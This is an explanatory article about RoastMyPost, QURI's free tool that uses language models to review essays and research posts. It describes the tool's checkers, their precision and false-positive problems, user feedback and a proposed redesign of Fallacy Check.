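# RoastMyPost and the automated review of drafts by language models

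## What RoastMyPost is, who made it and what it was for

RoastMyPost is a free web application that uses language models to review essays and research posts. Language models (LLMs) are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that write and judge text in response to instructions. RoastMyPost relies mostly on Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic. A user pastes in a draft or gives a link, picks some checkers, and a few minutes later reads their comments next to the relevant passages. Ozzie Gooen released the application on 17 December 2025 through the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, and put the source code online for anyone to inspect or run. In *Announcing RoastMyPost*, Gooen (2025) presented it mainly as an experiment in how people might build LLMs into their work on documents, and warned that the technology was still at an early stage.

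### QURI

Gooen founded QURI in 2019 after coming to believe that projects combining software with epistemics (the study and practice of forming accurate beliefs) were promising and that few people worked on them. The software was for researchers, especially those in the overlapping communities of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and rationality, whose members try to think and decide more accurately. Most of QURI's earlier software dealt with uncertain numbers, whereas RoastMyPost deals with prose. Guesstimate, which QURI maintains, is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold a range, such as "between 5 and 20", instead of a single value. Squiggle is a programming language for the same kind of estimate, and Squiggle Hub is a website where people store and share their Squiggle code.

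QURI stayed small. Nuño Sempere worked there full-time on research for a few years, and Slava Matyuhin followed as the engineer for Squiggle. By the time RoastMyPost came out, the staff was mainly Gooen, according to QURI's later account. RoastMyPost is therefore close to a one-person product, which helps explain some of its rough edges. Grants paid for QURI's work. By June 2022, it had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page.

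### From a draft to a set of comments

An author can submit a post to RoastMyPost by pasting the text as Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links) or by giving the web address of a public page. RoastMyPost imports posts directly from LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, and from the EA Forum, its counterpart in effective altruism. It fetches other pages as ordinary web pages. An unpublished draft usually has no public address, so the author has to paste it.

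Gooen recommended documents of 200 to roughly 10,000 words, with factual assertions and simple formatting, and the example is about the right size. Longer documents and those in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers, slow the tool down and cause errors. The tool can also do a basic review of a Squiggle model.

Next the author chooses evaluators. Each one reads the document and returns comments, a summary and sometimes a grade. QURI built the system evaluators, which usually have their own code and look for mistakes in facts, spelling, logic, arithmetic, links and forecasts. Users contribute custom evaluators, each usually a single written instruction to an LLM. The application recommends a few evaluators, and Gooen advised some scepticism about the rest because their quality varies.

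Then the author waits, normally for one to five minutes and longer when the site is busy. During that time most of the system evaluators cut the post into chunks, short pieces that they analyse separately from the rest, and run several checks at once to save time. They follow a fixed workflow, a sequence of steps that the programmer set in advance. The alternative is an agent, an LLM that chooses its own next step and might, for example, run another search when the first one turns up nothing useful. (QURI's documentation calls every evaluator an "agent". In the narrower sense hardly any of them are.)

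The results page shows the post with comments attached to particular passages, and the author can switch each evaluator's comments on and off. According to the documentation accompanying the code, QURI's *RoastMyPost*, an evaluation can also contain a summary, a longer analysis, ratings of each comment's importance, grades, and the evaluator's critique of its own work. After revising the post, the author can run the same evaluators again or add new ones. The application stores successive versions of a document with their evaluations and can export the results in a format that other programs read.

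Some of the comments are flags, which mark a passage as possibly containing an error. A flag on a passage with no error is a false positive. An evaluator's precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors, and its recall is the share of the real errors that it flags. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and an evaluator raises twenty flags, eight of which point to eight different errors. Its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. The other twelve flags are false positives, which the author still has to read.

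A LessWrong reader asked what RoastMyPost adds to pasting a post into a chatbot and asking for criticism. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Announcing RoastMyPost*, Gooen conceded that the custom evaluators are basically the same thing with particular instructions. The application also lets users re-run a custom evaluator, look through its past runs, and see how it judged many other documents. The system evaluators differ more from a chatbot, because QURI wrote specific code for most of them, and the link checker doesn't use an LLM. Gooen did not promise that any of this would work better than a good prompt written by the reader.

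### The uses Gooen had in mind

The launch post described eight uses, each with an invented person attached.

| Who | Use | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Polishing a draft | Alice looks for spelling mistakes, factual problems, mathematical errors and other weaknesses before publishing |
| Authors | Signalling trust in public | George has the key claims checked and links to the evaluation from the post, perhaps one day as a badge |
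| Research teams | Gatekeeping | Sophie, who runs a small research organisation, makes the evaluations part of the decision to publish |
| Research teams | Correcting LLM-written drafts | Samantha has LLMs write fact-heavy reports, then uses the evaluations to drive automated revisions |
| Readers | Checking before reading | Maren looks at a post's public evaluations for major errors before spending time on it |
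| Readers | Understanding and criticising | Chase reads with extra details, assumptions and suspected fallacies marked in the text |
| Researchers | Comparing models | Julian runs the evaluators on reports by several LLMs and compares the results |
| Researchers | Studying LLMs as aids to research | Mike browses evaluations to see what LLMs currently do well and badly |

Gooen thought RoastMyPost was already decent at polishing drafts and detecting basic errors. Using it for gatekeeping or public trust signals remained "aspirational", because those uses require high confidence in the results and the evaluators produced a significant rate of false positives. Gooen therefore recommended using it to raise issues for a person to review, and advised against treating its results as publicly authoritative.

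Much of the difference depends on who has to deal with a wrong flag. Alice wrote the draft and knows what each sentence is supposed to mean, so a mistaken comment takes her only a few seconds to dismiss. George's readers lack that knowledge and may well believe a flag on a sound claim. Missed errors also matter more in George's case, because a mistake that no evaluator notices appears with what looks like an endorsement. A badge therefore needs both high precision and high recall, whereas an author polishing a draft can benefit from a tool with low precision.

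The same test can be applied to the other uses, though Gooen did not do this. Samantha's revisions are automated, so nobody throws out the false positives, and a wrong flag could make a correct sentence incorrect. This is less of a problem for the errors Gooen gave as examples, invented links and bad arithmetic, because ordinary code can often check for them without an LLM. Maren has a harder task than Alice because Maren has to judge the flags before reading the post. Julian can still compare models despite a fair number of false positives, unless one model's style attracts more of them than the others'. False positives matter least to Mike, because the evaluators' mistakes are part of what he wants to see.

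Gooen also hoped that other people would add evaluators. Most of the application is general-purpose, so it can host ones written outside QURI. The launch post suggested checkers for an organisation's style guide, a particular journal's citation format, and medical or economic claims, as well as an evaluator that maps how the claims in an argument depend on each other. Users can build simple evaluators inside the application and connect more elaborate ones written in JavaScript.

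### Who sees the text

Users can make a document public or private, but even private documents are sent to outside services. At launch, almost all LLM requests went to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Searches went through an intermediary, OpenRouter, to Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web. Helicone, a monitoring service, tracked the requests. QURI's team can also see private material and, Gooen explained, occasionally looks through runs for problems and possible improvements. The launch post advised anyone who wants strong privacy guarantees not to use RoastMyPost. That advice applies to much of what researchers might want to check before publication, such as embargoed results or notes from confidential interviews.

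Because the code is open, an organisation that doesn't want its documents to pass through QURI can install its own copy, though the companies that run the LLMs still receive the text. The organisation needs a database and its own accounts with Anthropic or OpenRouter, and it pays its own bills. Helicone is optional.

One LessWrong user ran a post through RoastMyPost privately, then wanted to share the results, and reported that switching the document to public would apparently discard all its evaluations. An author who may want to share the results would do better to choose "public" from the start, or expect to run the evaluations again.

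### The move to maintenance

Replying to a reader on Christmas Day 2025, Gooen estimated spending perhaps a third of the year on the tool. Gooen expected to keep developing it, moving it to newer versions of Claude as they came out and adjusting the effort based on the response. In June 2026 QURI announced that it was going into "maintenance mode", in which it would keep its key software running but not develop new software or do new research.

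Gooen was leaving QURI to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and gave two reasons for becoming less satisfied with QURI. One was its limited budget for computing power, which already affected RoastMyPost. The fact checker examines only a limited number of claims per post because each one costs money to look up. The other was a growing concern that extremely capable AI might arrive within a few years. After a lot of deliberation, Gooen judged that the DeepMind job had the higher expected value, and considered a full-time return to QURI possible but unlikely.

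QURI now has no full-time employees. Gooen remains president of its board, a couple of part-time contractors stay on, and the organisation plans no new hires. It is closing two older forecasting projects, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already stopped working. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost stay online, but QURI ruled out major changes to them. It promised to pay for hosting, install security updates, keep the outside software they depend on up to date, and review other people's code contributions as time allows.

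QURI has enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance, which it defined as servers, software upkeep, and legal and bookkeeping costs. Gooen was not worried about sustainability and said that Guesstimate and Squiggle, the apps that matter most to QURI, were cheap and fairly simple to run. Each RoastMyPost evaluation that calls an LLM, however, adds to a bill from an outside company. Hourly and monthly limits on each user hold that bill down, and at launch Gooen planned to start charging if the tool became popular. New grants looked hard to get. In the discussion under the June announcement, Gooen said that most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks.

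The freeze matters most for the quality of the comments. In December Gooen had expected the tool to improve as better LLMs became available, but a newer model helps only once somebody connects it and checks that instructions written for the old one still work. QURI has not committed to doing that. Outsiders can, since the code is public, and Gooen invited anyone who wanted to improve or maintain the projects to get in touch. When one commenter offered to take over QURI as a whole, Gooen was willing to talk but doubted there was much to hand over beyond a simple brand and a niche community that knew its history.

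## How each checker works

RoastMyPost launched in December 2025 with seven main checkers. Six are system evaluators: Fact Check, Fallacy Check, Forecast Check, Math Check, Link Check and Spell Check. The seventh, EA Epistemic Auditor, is a single written instruction sent to an LLM with the whole post.

### From chunks to comments

Most system evaluators check a post's chunks in parallel where they can, then combine the comments. If a post has twelve chunks that each take ten seconds, checking them in parallel takes little more than ten seconds instead of two minutes.

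Gooen also put each job that needs an LLM into a narrow tool with its own web page, where a developer can test it separately. This makes it easier to find the faulty step when an evaluator gives a strange result. According to QURI's repository, evaluations wait in a queue, and the code retries failed ones after increasingly long pauses and records the cost of each evaluation.

At least one checker, Fallacy Check, filters its comments in a final step. When a LessWrong reader suggested checking each possible fallacy found in the chunks against the whole post, Gooen replied that the workflow already did something similar. After the chunk analysis has produced a long list of comments, an LLM receives the list and the full post, removes some of the comments and writes a summary. The launch post mentions a final filter only for Fallacy Check, so the other checkers may well have lacked one.

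The final step only removes comments, so it can raise precision by discarding false positives but can't raise recall by catching errors that the chunk analysis missed. Gooen thought the workflow needed a lot more tuning, and at launch preferred to show too many possible errors rather than too few.

### The seven checkers

The table follows the descriptions in the launch post. Sonnet 4.5 is a version of Claude, and Math.js is a code library for calculations.

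| Checker | What it examines | How it checks | What the author gets | Limits that Gooen stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Check | Factual claims | Searches with Perplexity, then judges the claim | A verdict on each claim it looked up | Often makes mistakes because of limited context; often stays with narrow disputes; covers a limited number of claims because of cost |
| Fallacy Check | Reasoning | Sonnet 4.5 works from a simple list of error types, and a last step filters the results | Flags on possible fallacies, and a summary | Overly critical; sometimes misses key context; no web search; expensive |
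| Forecast Check | Yes-or-no predictions with a percentage | Turns the prediction into a question for an LLM forecasting tool | A flag if the tool's estimate is very different from the author's | Few posts contain such predictions; limited context; very simple forecasting instruction |
| Math Check | Equations and sums | Calculates with Math.js, or falls back on an LLM's judgement | Flags on wrong results | Mostly simple arithmetic; doesn't always start where it should |
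| Link Check | Every link | Sends a request to the website | Flags on links with no page behind them | Many websites block such requests; no check that the page is relevant |
| Spell Check | Spelling and grammar | A script chooses UK or US spelling, then an LLM looks for mistakes | Flags on mistakes | Often wrong about UK and US spellings; sometimes flags other matters |
| EA Epistemic Auditor | The whole post | One simple instruction to an LLM | A general analysis, a numeric rating and up to five comments | No web search; fairly rough |

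Gooen recommended Spell Check and Link Check for any post. Fact Check and Fallacy Check work best on rigorous articles with many facts, and the launch post advised authors to use those two selectively.

### One paragraph through the checkers

The paragraph below is invented, and so are the town and the results that follow.

> Harwick had 42,000 residents in 2020. Its new clinic will cost £180,000 for staff and £65,000 for equipment, or £255,000 in all, and the council has published the full plan. There is a 90% chance that the clinic will open before July 2026.

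The words "the full plan" are linked. Suppose also that the post's introduction, in an earlier chunk, explains that its population figures exclude two outlying villages.

Fact Check searches for the claim about 42,000 residents through Perplexity. It finds a council page that gives 47,000, a figure that includes the villages, and flags the claim as wrong. This is a false positive. It is also a narrow dispute of the kind Gooen described, since the case for a clinic hardly depends on whether the town has 42,000 or 47,000 people. In a long post full of statistics, Fact Check might never have reached this claim.

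Math Check does better. Once it recognises that the second sentence contains a sum, Math.js adds 180,000 and 65,000 and gets 245,000. The post has 255,000, so Math Check correctly flags the total. The addition is reliable, but recognising the sum is less so, and if Math.js can't handle an expression, the result depends on an LLM's judgement. Spell Check might flag the same total, because Gooen noticed that it occasionally comments on mathematical mistakes.

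Link Check's code sends a web server a HEAD request to get information about a page without downloading its contents. If the response shows that the page exists, Link Check raises no flag, even if the page is about an unrelated subject. If a website blocks automated requests, Link Check can't confirm links to it, even when they work in a browser. For posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, Link Check uses the forums' own programming interfaces (APIs), though at launch it didn't yet do this for other pages there, such as user profiles.

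Forecast Check turns the last sentence into a question, perhaps "Will Harwick's new clinic open before 1 July 2026?" The forecasting tool runs searches through Perplexity, queries an LLM several times and arrives at, say, 40%. That is far from the author's 90%, so Forecast Check flags the sentence. This flag differs from the one on the sum because two forecasters can disagree without either having made an error, and the author may have visited the site last week and seen a finished building. If the author had written that the clinic "will probably open next summer", Forecast Check would have skipped the sentence because it gives no percentage to compare.

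Fallacy Check could flag the 90% for a different reason, that nothing in the paragraph supports it. If the support comes three paragraphs later, the final step can remove the comment, because the LLM then has the full post. Fallacy Check doesn't search the web, so for outside facts it relies on what Sonnet 4.5 learned from text collected up to a certain date. Gooen warned that Fallacy Check is particularly likely to make mistakes about anything later.

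EA Epistemic Auditor receives the introduction and the paragraph together, so it has the note about the villages. It can't look up the population, though, and would have to rely on whatever the LLM learned about Harwick in training.

### Claims cut from their surroundings

Fact Check's mistake about Harwick is a known problem with what researchers call "decompose-then-verify", a method in which a program breaks a text into small claims, searches for evidence on each one, and judges each separately. Researchers developed it largely to check answers written by LLMs, but the same problem occurs with essays written by people.

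Pronouns are the simplest case of missing context. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of factual claims in conversations with chatbots, gives the example "It was released in 2010", which nobody can check without knowing that "it" means the first iPad. A well-designed extraction program can replace the pronoun with the name. Other missing context is harder to spot because the claim looks complete without it.

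*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example of a claim that loses its context when extracted. A sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. A program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which reads well on its own. A search then finds that Smith opposes regulations on healthcare or AI, and the program marks the claim as false, even though these findings don't contradict the original sentence.

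Metropolitansky and Larson also show that a claim can lack context without harm. "The court" in a sentence about halting the Florida recount and securing Bush's presidency can only be the US Supreme Court. They therefore propose checking whether the missing context changes the verdict. Their test writes a second version of the extracted claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both and compares the results. The extracted claim fails if one version is judged true and the other false. The claim about Harwick fails because "Harwick had 42,000 residents in 2020" looks false next to the council's figure, but would be judged true with "excluding the outlying villages" added.

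The verdicts can also agree for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a program that shortens "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "an architect" and then supports the claim about Stephen Miller with a page about John Miller, who designs buildings. An author who reads only the verdict would miss the mistake, so it is worth opening the evidence behind a reassuring fact check as well as behind a flag.

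Claimify, the extraction method that Metropolitansky and Larson built, gives the LLM a chosen number of sentences from before and after the one it is working on, and can add the section headings. If a sentence has two plausible meanings and the context doesn't settle which is right, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even when part of it is clear and checkable, so an error in that part goes unexamined. With the three LLMs they tried, it dropped at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason, and overall it outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

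Keeping all the context inside the claim causes a different problem, which *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the program leaves the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim count as false, even though the population figure is right. Splitting it into the smallest possible claims separates the population from the date and the exclusion. TriQua instead stores the population as the core claim and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The program searches with all three together but scores them separately, so a wrong year gives 2/3 instead of 0.

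The improvement was small. Liu and colleagues compared automatic accuracy scores with human annotators' scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With their main LLM, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for a method that keeps the qualifiers inside each claim. Biographies are also fairly easy for such methods, because nearly every sentence is about the same person. For long documents, TriQua gives the LLM the preceding chunk as context, which would help with the claim about Harwick only if the note about the villages came just before it. In an essay, a definition may come two thousand words before the claim that depends on it, and the justification for a claim often comes later.

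Adding a few words of context to a claim works poorly when the context applies to a whole passage. Gooen acknowledged that the checkers had trouble telling genuine claims from claims inside a fictional scenario. A post may say at the top that everything below is imaginary, but a chunk from the middle won't include that statement.

### Evaluators that receive the whole post

EA Epistemic Auditor and the custom evaluators that Gooen described don't split the draft into chunks, so they avoid the problem of chunks, but the author gets less detail. Five comments on a 10,000-word post is one for every 2,000 words, so EA Epistemic Auditor is no substitute for checking each claim.

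A user can write a custom evaluator for almost any purpose. Examples in QURI's repository include critical analysis, constructive suggestions, background information, explanations of difficult concepts, and evaluation against the user's own criteria. The repository also describes an interface that lets other programs start or rerun an evaluation with the document owner's authorisation. A research team could use this to run the same custom evaluator on every new draft without opening the website.

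How much a checker adds to an ordinary chatbot depends on the work put into its prompt. When a LessWrong reader asked for help cutting wordy phrases, Gooen mentioned an earlier attempt at a "Clarity Coach" and doubted that RoastMyPost would have a massive advantage over a user's own LLM prompt. A really good version would take a fair amount of writing, testing and revision. Gooen did expect the checking to be easy to run in parallel. That seems right, because a wordy sentence is usually still wordy out of context, whereas a sound argument can look unsupported.

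None of the checkers available at launch looks for earlier work that made the same argument. An EA Forum reader requested this feature, and Gooen had thought about adding it. A simple version would be easy to build but not much better than asking Claude to run a search. Good background research on every claim in a post would be much harder.

### Fixed workflows and agents

After finding 47,000 for Harwick where the post has 42,000, an agent could have gone back to the post to look for a definition, or searched for how the council draws the town's boundary. Fact Check follows a fixed workflow, so it judged the claim only on what the first search found.

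Gooen found an example of this drawback after an EA Forum user complained about a fact check on an organisation's tactics. The checker appeared to have run one short search and found only the organisation's official account. Gooen thought a smart agent would have searched further. A few more searches would probably have produced the right answer, at a higher cost.

RoastMyPost used fixed workflows almost everywhere, with a small agent only in Math Check. Gooen considered fixed workflows simple and fast. QURI had tested agents and found them substantially more expensive and slower, for marginal gains. Fixed workflows also suit a free service because the number of steps is known in advance, so the cost of checking a post is roughly predictable. That cost is much harder to predict when an agent decides when to stop searching. Gooen planned to keep experimenting with agents as LLMs improved.

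Another way to spend more money is to keep the workflow and use a stronger LLM. Gooen tried this with Fallacy Check, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5, a more powerful and expensive version of Claude. The results seemed "a bit better", and the costs were much higher. Gooen was reporting an impression from some experimenting and gave no count of how many false positives went away, so this is weak evidence of how much a stronger LLM could help. The small improvement is consistent with the idea that missing context causes many of the errors, because a stronger LLM given the same chunk still lacks the rest of the post.

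The question had come from a LessWrong reader who would rather pay for the best results than use a free version. Gooen's main idea for such a reader was an agent that would review a document in depth and present a summary. Gooen guessed in December 2025 that this might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words with a top model like Opus. If the cost rises in proportion to length, a review of a 10,000-word post, the upper end of the recommended range, would cost $20 to $100. QURI had not built this system, and the guess covers only the cost of each additional review.

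Building it was the other obstacle. Gooen found the upfront work needed to do a decent job frustrating, especially because existing agents were not easy to call from another program. Gooen would have preferred to use a simple programming interface to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, but thought one didn't really exist yet. Without it, QURI would have had to build much more of an agent itself.

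Gooen was also considering competitions in which people would build their own review systems and QURI would compare the results with the judgements of a few researchers and LLMs. Such a comparison could measure how many more real errors a $50 review finds than a free one.

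## What users found, and how the fallacy checker was reworked

EA Forum readers welcomed the announcement of RoastMyPost. By June 2026 Gooen's post had 116 points and 14 comments, five of them Gooen's own replies. Readers can upvote a promising idea without trying it, so the points don't show whether the checkers work.

The comments are more informative. About ten people on the EA Forum and LessWrong described trying the tool, mostly on their own writing. They are a small, self-selected group, and none of them reported counting the errors in a post beforehand, so their comments can't be used to measure any checker's precision or recall. Authors also aren't neutral judges of flags on their own work. But several users described the flag and the passage in enough detail for an outsider to see what went wrong, so the comments are a decent guide to the kinds of mistakes the checkers make.

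### What users liked

RoastMyPost got its clearest praise for catching typos. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Gooen's announcement called it excellent at this, and considered typos a general weakness of LLMs, which tend to read what the author meant and overlook the error.

Another LessWrong user ran the tool on a technical post, almost certainly *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, and it found two real errors. One was an extra "the", and the other was in the explanation on which the whole post depends. The post concludes that filler tokens, meaningless symbols such as dots that an LLM produces before its answer, help with work that can be split up and done in parallel but don't allow a longer chain of reasoning. An LLM passes its input through a stack of layers, one after another, so a model with 50 layers gets 50 steps of processing however many dots it writes. The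 author had written that the layers operate in parallel, when in fact the operations within each layer do. Read literally, the mistake contradicts the argument, since layers that ran at once wouldn't provide a sequence of steps.

David Reinstein found RoastMyPost useful for posts and for considering research at The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research papers. In the comments under Gooen's EA Forum post, Reinstein described the interface as a little overwhelming, with many outputs on the page at once, some overlapping. Reinstein wanted the forums to try running some checks automatically on posts, drafts or even comments, perhaps only for authors who opt in. Readers could then vote on the checkers' assessments. Those votes would have provided a steady record of which flags people thought were wrong, which the launch version lacked.

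Aaron Bergman planned to keep using the tool, despite disagreeing with one of the supposed fallacies it had found. The filler tokens post's author also planned to keep using it, as did a LessWrong user who thought it worked quite well but strongly advised turning off Fallacy Check. Nick Laing promised to run every post through it before publishing, though he apparently hadn't tried it yet. Jamie Harris intended to test a couple more drafts, but suspected that the tool needed active development, which QURI has since stopped, or better LLMs before it would be useful.

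The LessWrong user who praised the typo detection said they got more overall from just prompting Claude. They found some of the tool's other flags useful, but said that a great many rested on simple misunderstandings of the text and that the tool offered very little advice on style. The comment doesn't include the prompt or any of the output, so it doesn't show which method is better in general. The result is plausible, though, because someone who pastes a post into Claude gives it the whole text, whereas most of the system evaluators work on chunks.

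### Support later in the post

Many of the bad flags were on claims that the author justified later. Aidan Kankyoku, an EA Forum user, had an introductory sentence flagged as a hasty generalisation, although most of the article was meant to support it. The filler tokens post had the same problem. Fallacy Check kept flagging supposed leaps of logic in its introduction, presumably because the justifications were in the second half. Some of the post's qualifications are in footnotes, which usually come at the very end of a Markdown file, even further from the sentences they qualify.

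Gooen agreed that chunking often caused such mistakes. But chunking can't fully explain them, because the LLM in Fallacy Check's final step had the whole post. That LLM had to match each comment in a long list to the passage that answered it, possibly several thousand words away, and it evidently missed some.

A fact check on *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* had a related problem. It rated the post's statement that a paper shows LLMs can use filler tokens to improve their performance as only partially true. The rating is defensible for that sentence alone, because the researchers had to train their model with specially designed examples, and it learned to use filler tokens for only one problem. But the post already explained these limits, and its purpose was to show how little the paper's result implies, so the author learned nothing from the comment and called it pedantic.

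Kankyoku also received two contradictory flags. One was for missing context about a study, and the other was a confirmation that the link in the same sentence provided that context.

### Views the author was criticising

Kankyoku's article described how most people see an issue, gave evidence that they see it that way, and then discussed the problems with their view. RoastMyPost flagged the view as unscientific, which was roughly Kankyoku's own opinion. Kankyoku thought the sentences just before and after made this clear. If so, a larger chunk wouldn't have helped much, because neighbouring sentences are normally in the same chunk already.

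A later commenter in Gooen's EA Forum thread had a worse experience when the tool marked a post's main thesis as false and cited as proof most of the arguments the post was written to rebut. This error is especially likely when an author argues against a popular position, because a web search on the thesis will mostly return pages that support the popular position.

The same commenter wanted to reply to the checker's comments, correct their mistakes, and see whether it could still find a flaw in the argument. A lesser complaint was that the comments sounded as if someone had told an LLM that an idiot wrote the post and asked it to explain why the post was wrong. The commenter would have preferred a more constructive tone, but not flattery or less accurate criticism. The tool had still helped with confusing phrases and suggested some further reading that looked useful.

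### Fiction, and models newer than the checker

One LessWrong user tested a post about *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows AI development through a fictional company called OpenBrain. According to the user, Fact Check treated the post as claiming that OpenBrain was real, when the post had only quoted the scenario. It also said that the scenario's "slowdown" ending involved international coordination, which the user considered the worse mistake. This second error has a different cause, since a checker can correctly treat a story as fiction and still misstate its plot.

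The post appears to be *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, and it would be hard for any checker that works on fragments. It quotes the company's plan from the scenario, a list of instructions for training AI systems called Safer-1, Safer-2 and Safer-3. It then alternates between the story and the real world, at one point naming GPT-5 as the best real match for the fictional Agent-0 on some criteria and Grok 4 on another. A chunk from that passage mixes real and invented systems, with little to distinguish them.

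On the same post, Fallacy Check made the opposite mistake, claiming that GPT-5 and Grok 4 don't exist. Both came out in the summer of 2025, and the post gives dates for them. Without a web search to correct it, Fallacy Check treated unfamiliar names as invented. The user asked whether the tool should double-check claims about new models. Gooen answered that searching the web adds costs and recommended treating the tool's results as possible errors to look into.

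### Too little searching

Fact Check searches the web, but Kankyoku found two cases where the search led to an error. In one, it stated that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps, which Kankyoku marked with an exclamation point. Gooen looked at the run and thought it had confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. These can differ a lot for animals slaughtered young, because several generations pass through a farm in a year. A careful researcher would check what each of the conflicting figures counts.

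In the second case, Kankyoku had written that ICAW, a campaign group, uses aggressive tactics. Fact Check disputed this after one short search, apparently based on some vague text on ICAW's website. An organisation's description of its own conduct is weak evidence of whether its tactics are aggressive.

Gooen also pointed out that Fact Check had confirmed most of the claims it investigated in the article, and that almost no post gets a clean result. Kankyoku accepted this but didn't think it made the tool useful. Confirming true claims doesn't improve a draft, and flagging true claims as false wastes the author's time, so the checker has to catch a good number of false claims to be worth using. Kankyoku had clicked through quite a few flags and seen almost none that called for an edit.

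### Philosophical writing

Anthony DiGiovanni tried EA Epistemic Auditor and another evaluator, CRIBS, on drafts of philosophical posts, and reported in February 2026 that both were too "allergic" to hedging. Philosophers often have a good reason to hedge, because "this may be wrong" and "this is wrong" are different claims. The evaluators also criticized passages he had included to prevent serious misreadings, and listed "hidden assumptions" that the posts discussed openly or that had no clear bearing on the argument.

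DiGiovanni's last complaint was that the evaluators sometimes flagged claims about missing evidence as unsupported. For example, if a post argues that nobody has shown that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable, an evaluator might flag the claim for lacking empirical support. But the claim is that the studies don't exist, and often the only available support for such a claim is a search that found nothing.

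EA Epistemic Auditor receives the whole post, so chunking can't explain its share of these mistakes. The LLM called an assumption hidden even though the post it was given discussed that assumption explicitly.

DiGiovanni still found the reviews somewhat useful for showing how readers might misunderstand a post. A flag that is wrong about the argument can therefore still be useful if readers are likely to make the same mistake. The author would naturally respond by adding a sentence to rule out the misreading, but the evaluators objected to that kind of sentence.

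### More flags or fewer

Gooen largely agreed with the complaints. Kankyoku estimated that about 60% of the bad flags came from Fallacy Check and 40% from Fact Check. Gooen called Fallacy Check "definitely too aggressive" and suggested skipping it for now. Gooen also told Bergman not to take its opinions too seriously.

The large number of flags was partly a choice. Gooen found it tricky to flag the important errors without flagging too much, and preferred too many flags to too few. This suits authors who check their own drafts and makes the tool easier to improve, since users can complain about a bad flag but will rarely notice a missing one. However, users may stop reading the flags, and one had already recommended turning off Fallacy Check.

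Gooen had already scaled back Fallacy Check. He found fallacy checking hard to do well in general and was thinking about "much more serious approaches". One LessWrong user liked the idea of keeping the existing system as a first pass and having a smarter process decide which criticisms were valid.

### Pull request 385

A redesign along similar lines appeared in QURI's code repository in January 2026, as pull request 385. A pull request is a set of changes that a program's maintainers can discuss, test and merge into the program. This one is best treated as a proposal, so the Fallacy Check on the website may still work as it did at launch. The redesign came soon after most of the comments and fits many of them, but Gooen knew about several of the problems before the launch, so the comments may not have led to it.

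In the proposed version, Fallacy Check reads the whole document from the start. Several extractors work in parallel, each listing possible problems. A judge then merges findings that describe the same problem and rejects those that don't hold up. Two filters target common types of false positive. One applies a charitable reading, which takes the author to mean the most sensible thing the words allow, and drops a finding if the problem disappears. The other looks for support elsewhere in the document. The redesign also gives the LLM date information so that it can allow for events after its training. Developers can compare a new run with baselines, which are saved results from earlier runs, to see which comments a change has added or removed.

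At launch, an LLM that had only the opening chunk of the filler tokens post flagged a leap of logic in the introduction, and only the final step could remove the flag. In the new design, the extractors also have the second half of the post when they read the introduction, so they may never raise the flag. If one of them does, the judge can reject the flag, and the support filter can still find the section that justifies the claim.

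| Part of the proposal | Reported problem it could address |
|---|---|
| Whole-document reading | Introductions flagged for claims that the post supports later; fiction separated from the passage that identifies it |
| Several extractors | Real errors that the checker misses |
| Judge | Repeated comments; flags based on simple misunderstandings |
| Charitable-reading filter | Views that the author reports in order to criticise them; pedantic objections |
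| Filter for support elsewhere | "Unsupported" claims with support in another section or a footnote |
| Date information | The claim that GPT-5 and Grok 4 don't exist |
| Saved baselines | The difficulty of tuning the checker without causing new mistakes |

More extractors should find more real errors, which could raise recall, but they will also produce more false positives for the later filtering steps to remove. The judge shouldn't accept a finding just because several extractors agree on it, since extractors that use the same LLM may all misread a passage in the same way.

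Charitable reading also has a drawback, because a filter that excuses awkward wording can excuse a real slip, much as LLMs overlook typos when they read for meaning. When the filler tokens author wrote that layers operate in parallel, a charitable reader who knew the subject would have guessed the intended meaning and moved on. RoastMyPost flagged the wording, and the author was glad it did. The support filter could similarly accept a later passage as support for a claim when the passage only repeats it.

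An LLM given the date December 2025 has a reason not to rely on its training data when a post names an unfamiliar model, but it would still need a web search to check whether the post describes that model correctly.

The redesign would probably cost more to run, and Fallacy Check was already one of the expensive evaluators. With three extractors, for example, the LLM reads a post three times before the judge begins, whereas at launch it read the post once, in chunks.

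Saved baselines could be the most useful part for whoever maintains the tool, since Gooen had found these workflows tricky and slow to work on. A developer who makes the charity filter stricter can see at once which comments disappear from a set of familiar posts. The comparison only shows what changed, so somebody still has to decide whether each lost comment was a false positive or had identified a real error.

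Many of the users' complaints weren't about Fallacy Check. The redesign wouldn't affect the fact checks on shrimps, ICAW and OpenBrain, or the reviews that DiGiovanni got from EA Epistemic Auditor and CRIBS. The EA Forum user whose thesis came back as "false" commented after June 2026, at least five months after the pull request, and reported some of the same problems as earlier users. QURI may never have merged the redesign, or it may not have worked well enough, but a "false" verdict on a thesis sounds more like Fact Check, which the redesign didn't change.

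## The case for and against automated critique before publishing

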